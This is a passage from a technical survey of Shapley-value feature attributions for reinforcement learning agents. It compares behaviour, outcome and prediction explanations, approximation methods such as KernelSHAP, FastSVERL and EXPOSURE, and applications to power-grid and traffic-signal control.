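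A difference in action values measures the size of the gap between two actions, but a greedy agent's choice depends only on which action has the highest value. In Gridworld-A, as an earlier section showed, the row changes the gap between north and south. North always has the highest value, so the agent always goes north and the behaviour game gives the row a Shapley value of zero.

Ties cause the opposite problem. At the first junction, turning left and turning right are both worth 8, so exact action values do not explain why the car turns right, which depends on how it breaks ties. The difference in value between left and right is 0 at the first junction and 10 at the second, an average of 5. Attributing this difference gives each feature −2.5 at the first junction, where each feature's outcome attribution is 0 and its behaviour attribution for turning right is +0.25. These attributions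 are all correct, but they explain the difference in action values, the agent's performance and its policy, respectively.

The objection also does not apply to every agent. In actor-critic methods such as DDPG, a separate network chooses the actions. The critic shapes that network during training, but deleting the critic afterwards would not change any actions. Explaining the critic might therefore help show why training produced a certain policy, but an explanation of the current policy has to use that policy's own outputs.

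### What the outcome game assumes

The outcome game seems closest to what people mean by a feature's importance, but it requires assuming how the agent would act without some of its inputs. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of the car. Agent A follows the arrow when it is visible and otherwise turns at random. Agent B can recognise the junction from either the arrow or the distance. The two agents behave identically when the signs are complete.

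At the second junction, Agent A collects 9 when the direction is known and 4 when it is not, so direction receives +5 and distance receives 0. For Agent B, each feature receives +2.5. The formula for $\pi_{\mathcal{C}}$ averages over the junctions that match the known distance, so it reproduces Agent B even if the real car's software reads only the arrow. Marginal averaging of a policy that reads only the arrow reproduces Agent A. The dispute over how to fill in unknown features therefore also applies to the outcome game, where the choice changes the return.

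Both versions assume that the agent tries to act as it normally would. A sensible driver with a missing sign might instead choose the turn with the higher average value. Turning left is worth 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second, an average of 8.5, while turning right is worth 8 and −1, an average of 3.5. This driver turns left when both features are missing and loses no value at either junction.

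| Assumed behaviour when information is missing | Return with neither feature, second junction | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the arrow, otherwise turns at random | 4 | +5 | 0 |
| Imitates its usual turns at matching junctions | 4 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Takes the turn with the higher average value | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The car that sees the full sign is the same in every row, so outcome attributions describe the agent together with an assumed fallback. Anyone reporting them should say what that fallback is. Beechey and colleagues' choice has the advantage of requiring no retraining and working for any policy, good or bad, but it is not a forecast of what particular software would do if a sensor failed.

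The outcome game can also miss features that strongly affect the environment. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *BXRL* that a feature can be deeply embedded in the dynamics and still receive zero if it isn't relevant to the agent's decisions. Suppose a delivery van has only one road to its depot. Its return is 8 when the road is clear and 2 in heavy traffic, and the two conditions are equally common. Traffic is the only feature. When traffic is heavy, the prediction game gives this feature −3, because knowing about it lowers the forecast from 5 to 2. The behaviour and outcome games both give it 0, because the van takes the same road whether or not it knows about the traffic.

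Zero is the right figure for deciding whether to buy a traffic sensor for the van's navigation. Neither zero nor −3 is the right figure for deciding whether to widen the road, since clearing the traffic would raise the return by 6. All three games vary what an agent or observer knows about the state without changing the state itself.

Rachum and colleagues also want to explain patterns that recur across many states, such as a self-driving car's tendency to follow other cars too closely. The behaviour game covers only one action in one state, so they propose measuring such a pattern as a single number computed from the policy and using that number as the payoff instead of the return. The Shapley values would then show how much each feature contributes to the pattern, even if the pattern has little effect on the agent's reward. The researchers have not yet implemented this.

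### When the critic is wrong

The critics in the examples so far have been exact. In the prediction game, Beechey and colleagues choose not to consider accuracy and explain whatever estimate the agent or observer makes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* avoids inaccurate estimates by studying only fully trained policies, on the grounds that partly trained ones have unreliable action values. But engineers often want an explanation because training has gone wrong.

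Suppose first that the car's actions come from a separate policy network and remain correct, but the critic outputs 5 instead of 9 at the second junction. The baseline falls to 6.5 and each feature receives $\tfrac12(5 - 6.5) = -0.75$, so the prediction attributions change from positive to negative. The behaviour and outcome attributions do not change, because the car still turns left and collects 9.

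Suppose the car acts greedily on its critic. At the second junction, the critic estimates a value of 7 for turning left and 8 for turning right, so the car turns right and leaves the map. If the car also turns right at the first junction, where the critic's estimate is 7, the estimates for the two right turns differ by 1, just as 8 and 9 do. The prediction attributions are therefore identical to those for a car that arrives safely.

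| Car | Estimates at the two junctions | Return from the second | Prediction, each feature | Behaviour, each feature | Outcome, each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives, exact critic | 8, 9 | 9 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +2.5 |
| Arrives, wrong critic | 8, 5 | 9 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +2.5 |
| Leaves the map, wrong critic | 7, 8 | −1 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the map, exact critic | −2, −1 | −1 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |

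The attributions are for the second junction, and the behaviour column refers to the turn the car actually takes. In the last row, the critic correctly predicts the failing car's returns, and the prediction attributions are still +0.25 each.

The behaviour and outcome attributions don't reveal the failure either. They are zero because the failing car turns right at both junctions whatever information it has, so hiding the sign changes nothing. A zero outcome attribution means the information doesn't affect the return, which is true both of an agent that needs no information and of one that makes the same mistake every time. An engineer can find the faulty critic more directly by comparing its estimate of 8 with the return of −1.

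## How are the attributions computed for large problems, and how accurate are they?

With $n$ state features there are $2^n$ coalitions, and the payoff of each is an average over all the states that match it. Beechey and Şimşek point out that the computation needed for one exact explanation therefore grows with $2^n$ times the number of states. This product is about 13,600 in the smallest version of Mastermind they use, which has 8 features and 53 states, and about $2 \times 10^{22}$ in the largest, which has 36 features and at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states.

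An analyst can reduce computation by evaluating fewer coalitions, approximating each payoff, or both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the number of coalitions and the computation needed for each payoff separately. Sampling more coalitions reduces the error from skipping some, but doesn't correct errors in the payoffs themselves.

### Sampling orderings

The simplest method follows Shapley's second formula, in which the players enter a room in random order. The analyst draws an ordering, reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the payoff. The average of a feature's changes over many orderings is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. Each ordering requires computing at most $n-1$ new payoffs, because all orderings share the empty and full coalitions.

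The changes within one ordering always add up to the full difference from the baseline, so even a single ordering satisfies efficiency, but its attributions can be far from the correct ones. At the first of the two road signs, whichever of direction and distance comes first receives the whole $-0.5$ and the other receives nothing, while the correct attributions are $-0.25$ each. Averaging over $m$ sampled orderings gives a standard error of $0.25/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.025 for 100 orderings and 0.0025 for 10,000.

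### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), is the least-squares method in the SHAP package. It approximates the characteristic function by a sum with one coefficient per feature, and each payoff helps determine every feature's share.

1. Compute the baseline $v(\emptyset)$ and the full payoff $v(\mathcal{F})$.
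2. Draw coalitions at random from all the others, with probabilities proportional to $\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|\mathcal{C}|}\,|\mathcal{C}|\,(n-|\mathcal{C}|)}$.
3. Compute the payoff of each coalition drawn.
4. Choose the coefficients $\beta_i$ that minimise the average of $\bigl(v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \beta_i - v(\mathcal{C})\bigr)^2$, subject to $\sum_i \beta_i = v(\mathcal{F}) - v(\emptyset)$.

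If the regression includes every coalition with these weights, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With eight features, 44% of the sampled coalitions have either one member or seven.

The roll of 3 and 6 in the earlier dice game shows how the constraint works. The payoff is 0.66 with neither die known, 0.45 with only the 3, 0.90 with only the 6, and 0.67 with both. Without the constraint, coefficients of $-0.21$ and $+0.24$ would fit the two single-die payoffs exactly. They add up to 0.03, but the constraint requires a sum of 0.01. The two single-die coalitions have equal weight, so the best fit subtracts 0.01 from each coefficient, giving $-0.22$ and $+0.23$, the same attributions as before.

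In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) studied the error from sampling only some of the coalitions. They could not prove that the estimates are unbiased, but in their experiments the bias was negligible and almost all of the error was random. An alternative that is provably unbiased needed far more samples. They also proposed drawing each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. On four datasets, the original method needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same accuracy, about nine times on average.

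Pairing helps because the Shapley formula can be rearranged into differences between complementary coalitions:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{\mathcal{C} \ni i} \frac{(|\mathcal{C}|-1)!\,(n-|\mathcal{C}|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(\mathcal{C}) - v(\mathcal{F} \setminus \mathcal{C})\bigr]$$

For the die showing 3, this is $\tfrac12(0.45 - 0.90) + \tfrac12(0.67 - 0.66) = -0.22$. Any part of the characteristic function that is the same for a coalition and its complement cancels out, so *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits only the part that changes sign between them. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing benefits KernelSHAP and reports very accurate average estimates from 256 samples in its example.

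Covert and Lee also suggest that the analyst stop sampling when the largest standard error is below some fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. The standard error measures only the error from sampling coalitions. If the analyst fills in zeros for unknown features in Gridworld-A, KernelSHAP will converge on $+1$ for $y$ in state 1, and the confidence interval will shrink around that number even though the conditional answer is $-0.5$.

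### Estimating the payoffs

Marginal payoffs are easy to estimate because the analyst can take the unknown features from any stored state. Conditional payoffs need states that agree with the known features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) divides the methods for estimating conditional payoffs into two families. Monte Carlo methods generate values for the unknown features and average the model's outputs, while regression methods predict that average directly.

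The most direct Monte Carlo method averages over stored states that match the explained state on the known features. When there are too few exact matches, the analyst can instead weight each stored state by how close it is to the explained state on those features. A wider weighting gives more states to average but captures less of the dependence between features. If it is so wide that all stored states count equally, the method becomes marginal averaging, so widening it to get more data moves the analyst from one side of the earlier dispute to the other.

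A second option is to fit a probability distribution to the states and draw the unknown features from it. Olsen and colleagues found that a parametric distribution, such as a multivariate normal, generally gave the most accurate attributions if its form was nearly right. When the form was unknown, good choices were a generative model (a neural network trained to produce realistic values) or a regression model similar in form to the model being explained. Regression methods were often slow to train but quick to use, and Monte Carlo methods were the reverse.

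Frye and colleagues compared a generative model with a masked-input regression network, the surrogate described earlier. They found the surrogate more stable and better performing, and the generative model more flexible. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) considers these two approaches the most promising and notes that researchers can reuse a good generative model of a popular dataset for their own predictors. For a reinforcement learning agent, one generative model could serve several critics or all the action values, as long as the policy stays the same. Changing the policy changes the distribution of states, so the analyst has to retrain the generative model. The survey left open how much an imperfect surrogate distorts the attributions.

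### Critics built from kernels

For one class of models, the averages have a formula. A kernel machine makes predictions from the similarity between a new input and stored examples. Suppose a critic has the form $\hat V(s) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,k(s_j, s)$, where the $s_j$ are $N$ stored states, the $\alpha_j$ are learned weights and $k$ measures similarity. If $k$ is a product of one similarity per feature, it splits into a factor $k_{\mathcal{C}}$ for the known features and a factor $k_{\bar{\mathcal{C}}}$ for the unknown ones. Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, use this to write the payoff as

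$$v_s(\mathcal{C}) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,k_{\mathcal{C}}(s_j, s) \sum_l w_l\,k_{\bar{\mathcal{C}}}(s_j, s_l)$$

The inner sum averages over the unknown features of the stored states. For marginal payoffs every weight $w_l$ is $1/N$. For conditional payoffs the weights come from a regression on the known features:

$$w = (K_{\mathcal{C}} + N\eta I)^{-1} k_{\mathcal{C}}(s)$$

Here $K_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the matrix of similarities between stored states on the known features, $k_{\mathcal{C}}(s)$ lists their similarities to $s$, and $\eta$ is a small constant that stabilises the calculation. In the road-sign example, suppose the kernel counts only exact matches and the observer knows that the arrow points right. The "right, 10 miles" sign then has a weight close to 1 and the other sign has a weight of 0, as conditional averaging requires.

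The method doesn't require sampling the unknown features or modelling their distribution. Chau and colleagues tested it on two features with a curved relationship, for which they could calculate the true attributions. Its marginal version was much faster than KernelSHAP and exactly as accurate, since the two are mathematically equivalent. Its conditional version was consistently more accurate than drawing the unknown feature from a fitted normal distribution, but this test favours the method because a normal distribution can't represent a curved relationship.

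The formula makes each payoff faster to compute but does not reduce the number of coalitions, so the last step is still KernelSHAP's regression. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) avoids sampling coalitions, but does so by using a different characteristic function. These formulas apply only to kernel methods, which is the larger obstacle for reinforcement learning because most critics are neural networks. An engineer can choose a kernel critic from the start, as in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the attributions during training.

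### FastSVERL's two networks

Sampling methods repeat their computation for every state and whenever the policy changes. FastSVERL (Beechey and Şimşek, NeurIPS 2025) instead trains networks that produce explanations for any state. It uses two networks in addition to the critic to explain a value estimate.

The first network, the characteristic network, estimates payoffs. It is a surrogate of the kind described earlier, and its parameters $\beta$ minimise the same squared-error loss, $L(\beta)$. Very large placeholder values made training unstable, so Beechey and Şimşek chose values close to the real ones.

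The second, the Shapley network, takes a complete state and outputs one attribution per feature. Its design comes from *FastSHAP* (2021), which turned KernelSHAP's regression into a training loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{C}}\Bigl[\bigl(v_s(\mathcal{C}) - v_s(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \hat\phi_i(s;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The coalitions follow KernelSHAP's probabilities, and the payoffs come from the first network. Nothing in this loss makes the outputs add up correctly, so FastSVERL divides the discrepancy equally among the features:

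$$\phi_i \approx \hat\phi_i(s;\theta) + \frac1n\Bigl(\hat V^\pi(s) - v_s(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_j \hat\phi_j(s;\theta)\Bigr)$$

The correction is divided equally among the features because KernelSHAP's weights treat them all alike, so imposing the constraint moves every coefficient by the same amount. A network that reaches the minimum of its loss therefore gives exact Shapley values after the correction. *FastSHAP* proves that the correction also brings imperfect estimates closer to the true values if the baseline is correct.

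### Dropping the characteristic network

Training the first network takes a large part of the total computation. Beechey and Şimşek propose doing without it by drawing one visited state $s'$ that matches $s$ on the known features, and using the critic's output for $s'$ in place of the payoff:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{C}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p^\pi(\cdot \mid s_{\mathcal{C}})}\Bigl[\bigl(\hat V^\pi(s') - v_s(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \hat\phi_i(s;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

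Each target is noisy but correct on average. Covert and Lee had used the same idea to speed up global explanations, replacing an average payoff with a single random outcome.

The published proof moves the average over $s'$ inside the square and treats the two losses as equivalent, but they differ by the variance of the critic's output among matching states. That variance does not depend on the network's parameters, so the same attributions minimize both losses and the conclusion holds. In Gridworld-A, perfect attributions leave a loss of 0.125 with single samples and zero with exact payoffs.

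For behaviour explanations in the smallest Mastermind game, the sampled version converged before the two-network version had finished training its first network. It was as accurate as training on exact payoffs and halved the total training time. The appendix reports that the sampled version also converged faster for explanations of value estimates, and carried over no errors from a characteristic network.

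These games have discrete features, so matching states are easy to find. With continuous measurements, the only stored match for $s$ may be $s$ itself, and all features then receive equal shares, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example of values that occur only once. The two-network version has this problem less because a sufficiently smooth characteristic network averages over nearby states. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that continuous states are a challenge and suggest learning a model of the state distribution, which would again require training a second network.

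### Tests against exact attributions

In the smallest Mastermind game, the agent has two guesses to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. Each guess occupies four features, two for its letters and two for its clues. The main experiment concerns outcome explanations, which need one network for the agent's behaviour without some features, one for the resulting return and one for the Shapley values. In 20 runs, all three networks reached mean squared errors below 0.01, averaged over states and features.

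For value estimates, the appendix compares both networks with exact values in this game, in a gridworld with seven states, and in a larger Mastermind game with 15 features and over 100,000 states, which is about the limit for exact calculation. The errors became low in all three environments, but Shapley networks trained on approximate payoffs were less accurate than those trained on exact ones. Because Shapley values are linear, if the approximate game is the true game plus an error, its Shapley values are the true ones plus the Shapley values of the error.

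A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. Whether this error is small depends on the size of the attributions. In Gridworld-A, a network that had learned nothing about the features and always output zero would score 0.0625 after the efficiency correction. Reporting this baseline alongside the errors would make them easier to judge.

To study scaling, Beechey and Şimşek used a grid in $n$ dimensions, with one coordinate per feature, and counted the training updates needed to reach a loss of 0.01. They did this for behaviour in the main text and for value estimates in the appendix, with similar results. The number of updates grew roughly as a power of the number of states. With the number of states held fixed, adding features made little difference. This removes the explicit factor of $2^n$, but adding a feature usually adds states. For example, a grid with sides of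 length $l$ has $l^n$ states.

### Why a low training loss does not show accuracy

The largest tests used four-letter codes from a three-letter alphabet, with four, five or six guesses. No exact attributions are available for these games, so the results show only whether training stabilized. The table gives averages over 10 runs for explanations of value estimates.

| Guesses | Features | States, at least | Characteristic network: updates | Final loss | Shapley network: updates | Final loss |
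|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | $4.3 \times 10^7$ | 1,080,000 | 0.254 | 601,000 | 0.157 |
| 5 | 30 | $3.5 \times 10^9$ | 1,070,000 | 0.274 | 593,000 | 0.177 |
| 6 | 36 | $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ | 988,000 | 0.033 | 918,000 | 0.170 |

The number of updates hardly rises as the number of states grows more than six-thousandfold, which is encouraging for the amount of computation needed. Beechey and Şimşek state that the losses do not measure accuracy, and small examples show why.

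Even a perfect characteristic network has a positive loss, because hidden features leave the critic's output uncertain. In Gridworld-A, if training hides each feature half of the time, exact payoffs give a loss of 0.125. The loss would also be lower for a critic whose outputs varied less, even if the network had learned no better. The fall from 0.274 to 0.033 in the table could therefore reflect a better network or less variation in the critic's outputs.

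The Shapley network's loss also usually has a minimum above zero, because a sum of separate contributions can't reproduce a game whose players interact. In the parliamentary vote with a 51-vote majority, the best unconstrained output is 0.4 for each party, with a loss of 0.1. The efficiency correction turns this into the exact answer of $1/3$ each. A final loss of 0.17 could come from such interactions, poor training, or both.

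Even with a loss of zero, the Shapley network can give wrong attributions if the characteristic network is inaccurate. Suppose that the characteristic network for Gridworld-A outputs 8 instead of 8.5 when only $x = 1$ is known. The Shapley network can fit the resulting payoffs for state 1 perfectly, and after the correction it gives $-0.25$ to each coordinate. The correct attributions are 0 for $x$ and $-0.5$ for $y$. Checking the sum would not detect this error, because the correction makes any output for this state add up to $-0.5$.

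An analyst can partly check the characteristic network without exact attributions by estimating the lowest loss that any such network could reach for a given coalition. The estimate is half the average squared difference in critic output between two states drawn independently from those that match the coalition. In the left column of Gridworld-A, the outputs are 8 and 9, so the estimate is 0.25. A network whose loss is well above that has not learned the payoff. The check works best when many states match the coalition, which happens when few features are known, so it leaves larger coalitions untested.

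### Explaining an agent while it learns

FastSVERL's explanation networks can keep training, so in an experiment on value estimates, Beechey and Şimşek updated them while an agent learned the smallest Mastermind game. They updated the networks 1, 2, 10 or 50 times for each update to the agent.

The error was low at the start in every case, but only because an untrained agent's estimates hardly depend on the features and an untrained Shapley network outputs values near zero. As the agent improved, the error rose sharply with 1 or 2 updates, at about the time the agent's return rose fastest, but stayed relatively low with 10 or 50 updates. The explanations are thus least reliable during rapid learning, when an engineer may most want to consult them, and keeping them accurate took many more updates than training the agent did.

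### Reusing data from earlier policies

The losses above require states from the current policy's occupancy distribution. If collecting new data is expensive, the analyst may have to use a replay buffer filled by earlier policies. The standard correction multiplies the loss for each stored state by $p^\pi(s)/p^{\mathcal{B}}(s)$, where $p^{\mathcal{B}}$ is the distribution of states in the buffer. Both frequencies are unknown, so Beechey and Şimşek replace their ratio with a ratio of action probabilities:

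$$L(\beta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t) \sim \mathcal{B}}\left[\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\ell(s_t;\beta)\right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the old policy that chose action $a_t$, and $\ell(s_t;\beta)$ is the loss for state $s_t$. That loss does not depend on the action. For a given state, the average weight is

$$\sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s_t)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a \mid s_t)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t) = 1$$

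provided the old policy could take every action that the new one might. On average, then, the weights leave every state's share of the loss where it was. They add noise without correcting the distribution of states.

In Gridworld-A, for example, a randomly moving agent spends two thirds of its time in the bottom row, while the trained agent spends half. The correct weights are therefore 0.75 for the bottom row and 1.5 for the middle row. The action ratio is 4 when the random agent went north and 0 otherwise, which averages 1 in both rows. The weighted data therefore still have two thirds of their weight in the bottom row, and the baseline is 8.333 instead of 8.5.

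A valid weight has to depend on the actions that led to a state, because those actions determine how often the agent reaches it. One can multiply the action ratios of all earlier steps in the episode. For the random agent, this correctly gives the two rows equal total weight, but such products vary enormously in long episodes.

Beechey and Şimşek nevertheless found that weighting reduced the error of the characteristic networks for both behaviour and value estimates in the smallest Mastermind game, although training on new data remained better. In the seven-state gridworld, using the weights as written gave a larger error than using none, as added noise would. They got the best results from old data by dividing the weights in each training batch by their sum, and they did this in all their experiments with old data.

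Normalising may help because it can favour data from policies that resemble the current one, which tend to contain more suitable states. The derivation does not mention this effect. Suppose a batch contains one state from the trained agent, with a weight of 1, and one from the random agent, with a weight of 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Both weights average 1, but after normalisation the random agent's state has an average share of $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac45 = 0.2$ instead of a half. The effect shrinks in larger batches, and the experiments do not test whether it accounts for the improvement. They support normalised weighting as a heuristic in two small environments, but the formula does not guarantee that it recovers the right distribution.

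### EXPOSURE

Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, compared approximate attributions of $Q$ with exact ones for several kinds of agent. They used two games small enough for them to evaluate every coalition. One was tic-tac-toe, which has nine features, played against either a random opponent or a near-perfect one that sometimes moved at random. The other was Minesweeper on a four-by-four board with three mines, where the agent has to uncover the safe squares without seeing the mines.

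Their agent, also called EXPOSURE, uses one network for acting and explaining. An encoder turns a board with any set of squares hidden into a belief, which is a probability distribution over an internal summary of the board. Training pushes the belief for a partly hidden board towards the belief for the complete board. A second component predicts the return from the belief, and a third fills in the hidden squares. The agent uses the full observation when playing, so it avoids the handicap of the Connect Four agents that trained by playing with hidden colours.

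The researchers compared it with a Q-network trained directly on masked boards and with a surrogate fitted to a standard Q-network. For each board, they ranked the squares by approximate attribution and again by exact attribution, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The table gives averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Setting | EXPOSURE | Masked Q-network | Standard Q-network with surrogate |
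|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Tic-tac-toe, near-perfect opponent | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Minesweeper | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

EXPOSURE did best in all three settings, but against a random opponent its lead over the masked Q-network was no larger than the variation between seeds. It has about four times as many parameters as the masked Q-network, but enlarging that network to a similar size did not close the gap. EXPOSURE also played at least as well as the alternatives, matching them at tic-tac-toe and winning 75.5% of Minesweeper games, against 49.5% for the better alternative.

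A correlation of 0.67 leaves considerable disagreement. With nine squares and no ties, a typical square is about two places from its correct rank. The correlation also ignores the size of the attributions, so doubling all of them would not change it. This helps explain how Beechey and Şimşek could find low squared errors with a similar type of surrogate. When many attributions are close to zero, small errors can reorder the features without adding much to the squared error.

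Farhadyar and colleagues evaluated all the coalitions, so the disagreement comes from the payoffs, not from sampling coalitions or using a Shapley network. In a larger problem, those two sources would add further error. The result suggests that estimating conditional averages is a serious difficulty even in tic-tac-toe.

The exact attributions use each agent's own $Q$, so the test does not penalise an agent for inaccurate values. To check that the quality of $Q$ did not explain the differences between methods, the researchers estimated every agent's payoffs in the same way, from matching boards among 10,000 that the optimal policy visits. The correlations then differed by at most 0.06 between methods, which suggests that the original payoff estimates were the main source of the differences. Part of the error may come from the choice of comparison states, because the exact payoffs use the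 optimal policy's boards while the networks trained on boards from their own agents' play.

EXPOSURE also explains how uncertain the return is. When the agent knows only the features in $\mathcal{C}$, the variance of the return splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G \mid s_{\mathcal{C}}, a) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(Q^\pi(S,a) \mid s_{\mathcal{C}}\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid S, a) \mid s_{\mathcal{C}}\bigr]$$

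The first part comes from the hidden features and disappears when the agent sees everything. The second comes from future chance events, such as a random opponent's moves. The players are again the features, and a positive attribution means seeing the feature reduces the variance. In the earlier delivery van example, the return is 8 on a clear road and 2 in heavy traffic. Its variance is 9 if traffic is unknown and 0 if it is known, so traffic receives $+9$ in both conditions. An explanation of the value estimate instead gives traffic $+3$ when the road is clear and $-3$ when traffic is heavy.

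Seeing a feature can reveal how much future chance events still matter, though it can't remove them. On one tic-tac-toe board, seeing the random opponent's weak move on an edge square lowered the expected remaining randomness most. The rank correlations for this second part were between 0.69 and 0.85. For the part due to hidden features, they were 0.64 and 0.42 in the two versions of tic-tac-toe, higher than for the other methods but lower than EXPOSURE's own correlations for $Q$. Farhadyar and colleagues caution that agreement in rank does not show that the predicted variances have the right size. Neither part includes uncertainty from the agent's imperfectly learned values.

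## What have these explanations been used for, and what can be inferred from them?

Engineers have applied Shapley values to critics trained for power grids and traffic lights, and one algorithm uses the attributions in training an agent. People can draw unsupported conclusions even from accurate attributions, and one of the SVERL developers' own examples includes such a conclusion.

### Power grids and traffic lights

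A power grid can fail too quickly for human operators to react, which is one reason to have reinforcement learning agents handle emergencies. *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations* (2024) argues that operators will act on an agent's proposals only if they find them convincing, and that investigators need to understand the agent if a failure causes damage.

*Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) followed up a 2020 conference paper that applied SHAP to the same problem. Beechey and colleagues classify both papers as explaining a state-value function, with SHAP's usual marginal averaging. Such attributions can show an operator which measurements raise or lower the predicted return, but not why the agent chose a control action.

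Marginal averaging can also produce power grid states that never occur, because voltages at neighbouring points tend to rise and fall together and a coalition may keep one while replacing the other. According to the 2024 energy paper, earlier work on emergency control provided "at least initial interpretations" of its networks. Attributions with these limitations can support that modest claim.

Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, trained a deep Q-learning agent and used SHAP to show how each feature affects each action. They present the result as an explanation of the agent's policy, but Beechey and colleagues again classify it as a marginal explanation of the value function. The two descriptions are closer than usual here because a Q-learning agent normally takes the action with the highest estimated value,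 though explaining each estimate separately can still mislead.

Suppose a critic for a crossroads observes whether it is rush hour and which road has the longer queue. All four combinations are equally common. Rush hour lowers the value of every signal setting by 10, and giving green to the road with the longer queue adds 1. The table shows the attributions in rush hour, when the north–south road has the longer queue.

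| Quantity explained | Rush hour | Longer queue on north–south road |
|---|---|---|
| Value of green for north–south | −5 | +0.5 |
| Value of green for east–west | −5 | −0.5 |
| Difference between the two | 0 | +1 |

Rush hour contributes the most to both value estimates but has no effect on which action the agent chooses. An analyst looking only at the chosen action would wrongly conclude that the agent turns the north–south light green mainly because of rush hour. Schreiber and colleagues also report that their approach improved travel time by about 21%, but this result reflects the controller's performance and is not evidence about the explanations.

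Researchers still do this kind of work on traffic control. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) again point to the opacity of deep reinforcement learning in safety-critical infrastructure. Most other early applications of SHAP to reinforcement learning, such as in drone navigation and production control, explained policies.

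### Training an agent with its critic's attributions

*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) introduces an algorithm called RSA2C. It has an actor that chooses actions, a value critic that estimates $V$, and an advantage critic, all of which are kernel methods. Each round of training has five steps.

1. The agent acts with its current policy and collects new data.
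2. The algorithm computes Shapley values for the value critic's output, using the kernel formulas of Chau and colleagues.
3. It converts them into one weight $w_i$ per feature.
4. It updates the actor and the advantage critic, using the weights to measure how similar two states are.
5. It updates the value critic without the weights, since otherwise the attributions would influence the estimates they explain.

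The similarity of two states $s$ and $s'$ is

$$\kappa(s,s') = \exp\Bigl(-\tfrac12 \sum_i w_i\,(s_i - s'_i)^2\Bigr), \qquad w_i = \max(\phi_i, \varepsilon_0)$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is a small positive number. If a feature has a large weight, two states that differ in it count as dissimilar, and the policy can easily treat them differently. If its weight is tiny, the policy almost ignores the difference. The formula assumes that the importances $\phi_i$ are already nonnegative, so training can use the size of a feature's influence but not its direction. With signed Shapley values, the $y$ coordinate in Gridworld-A would get the minimum weight in the bottom row, where its attribution is $-0.5$, and a large one in the middle row.

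RSA2C has two versions, one based on kernel mean embeddings (RSA2C-KME) and one based on conditional mean embeddings (RSA2C-CME). The paper's abstract calls RSA2C-KME on-manifold and RSA2C-CME off-manifold, but the equations have these labels the other way round, and the equations are correct. RSA2C-KME averages over the unknown features without regard to the known ones, so it is the marginal (off-manifold) version, and RSA2C-CME is the conditional (on-manifold) one.

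The researchers tested both on three simulated control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, walking on two legs, and walking on four legs ("Ant"). The table shows average returns over 10 training runs, where higher is better. PPO, like SAC, is a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | Pendulum | Two-legged walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA2C, marginal | −140 | 279 | 962 |
| RSA2C, conditional | −142 | 276 | 971 |
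| Same design, equal weights | −693 | 265 | 957 |
| Same design, no attributions | −719 | 264 | 954 |
| Older kernel actor-critic | −900 | 225 | 965 |
| SAC | −161 | 314 | 3,764 |
| PPO | −205 | 202 | 677 |

On the pendulum, the learned weights improved the return by more than 550 points over equal weights. On the two-legged walker, the gain was 11 to 14 points, and the compared methods' standard deviations ranged from 7 to 30. On Ant, the learned weights gave practically no gain, and the older kernel method scored between the two versions of RSA2C. The researchers attribute this plateau to the limited capacity of their kernel representation, a limit that SAC's neural networks do not share.

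The pendulum result shows that unequal weights can help a kernel policy learn, but it is much weaker evidence that the attributions divide the value estimate correctly. The marginal and conditional versions produced different attributions but nearly equal returns, so the returns can't show which attributions are right. Late in training, the marginal version ranked the cosine of the pendulum's angle first, its sine second and its speed of rotation last. The conditional version spread the credit more evenly, with sine and cosine jointly first. The marginal version has a known defect in this task, because it can evaluate the critic on a cosine of 1 together with a sine of 1, which no angle has.

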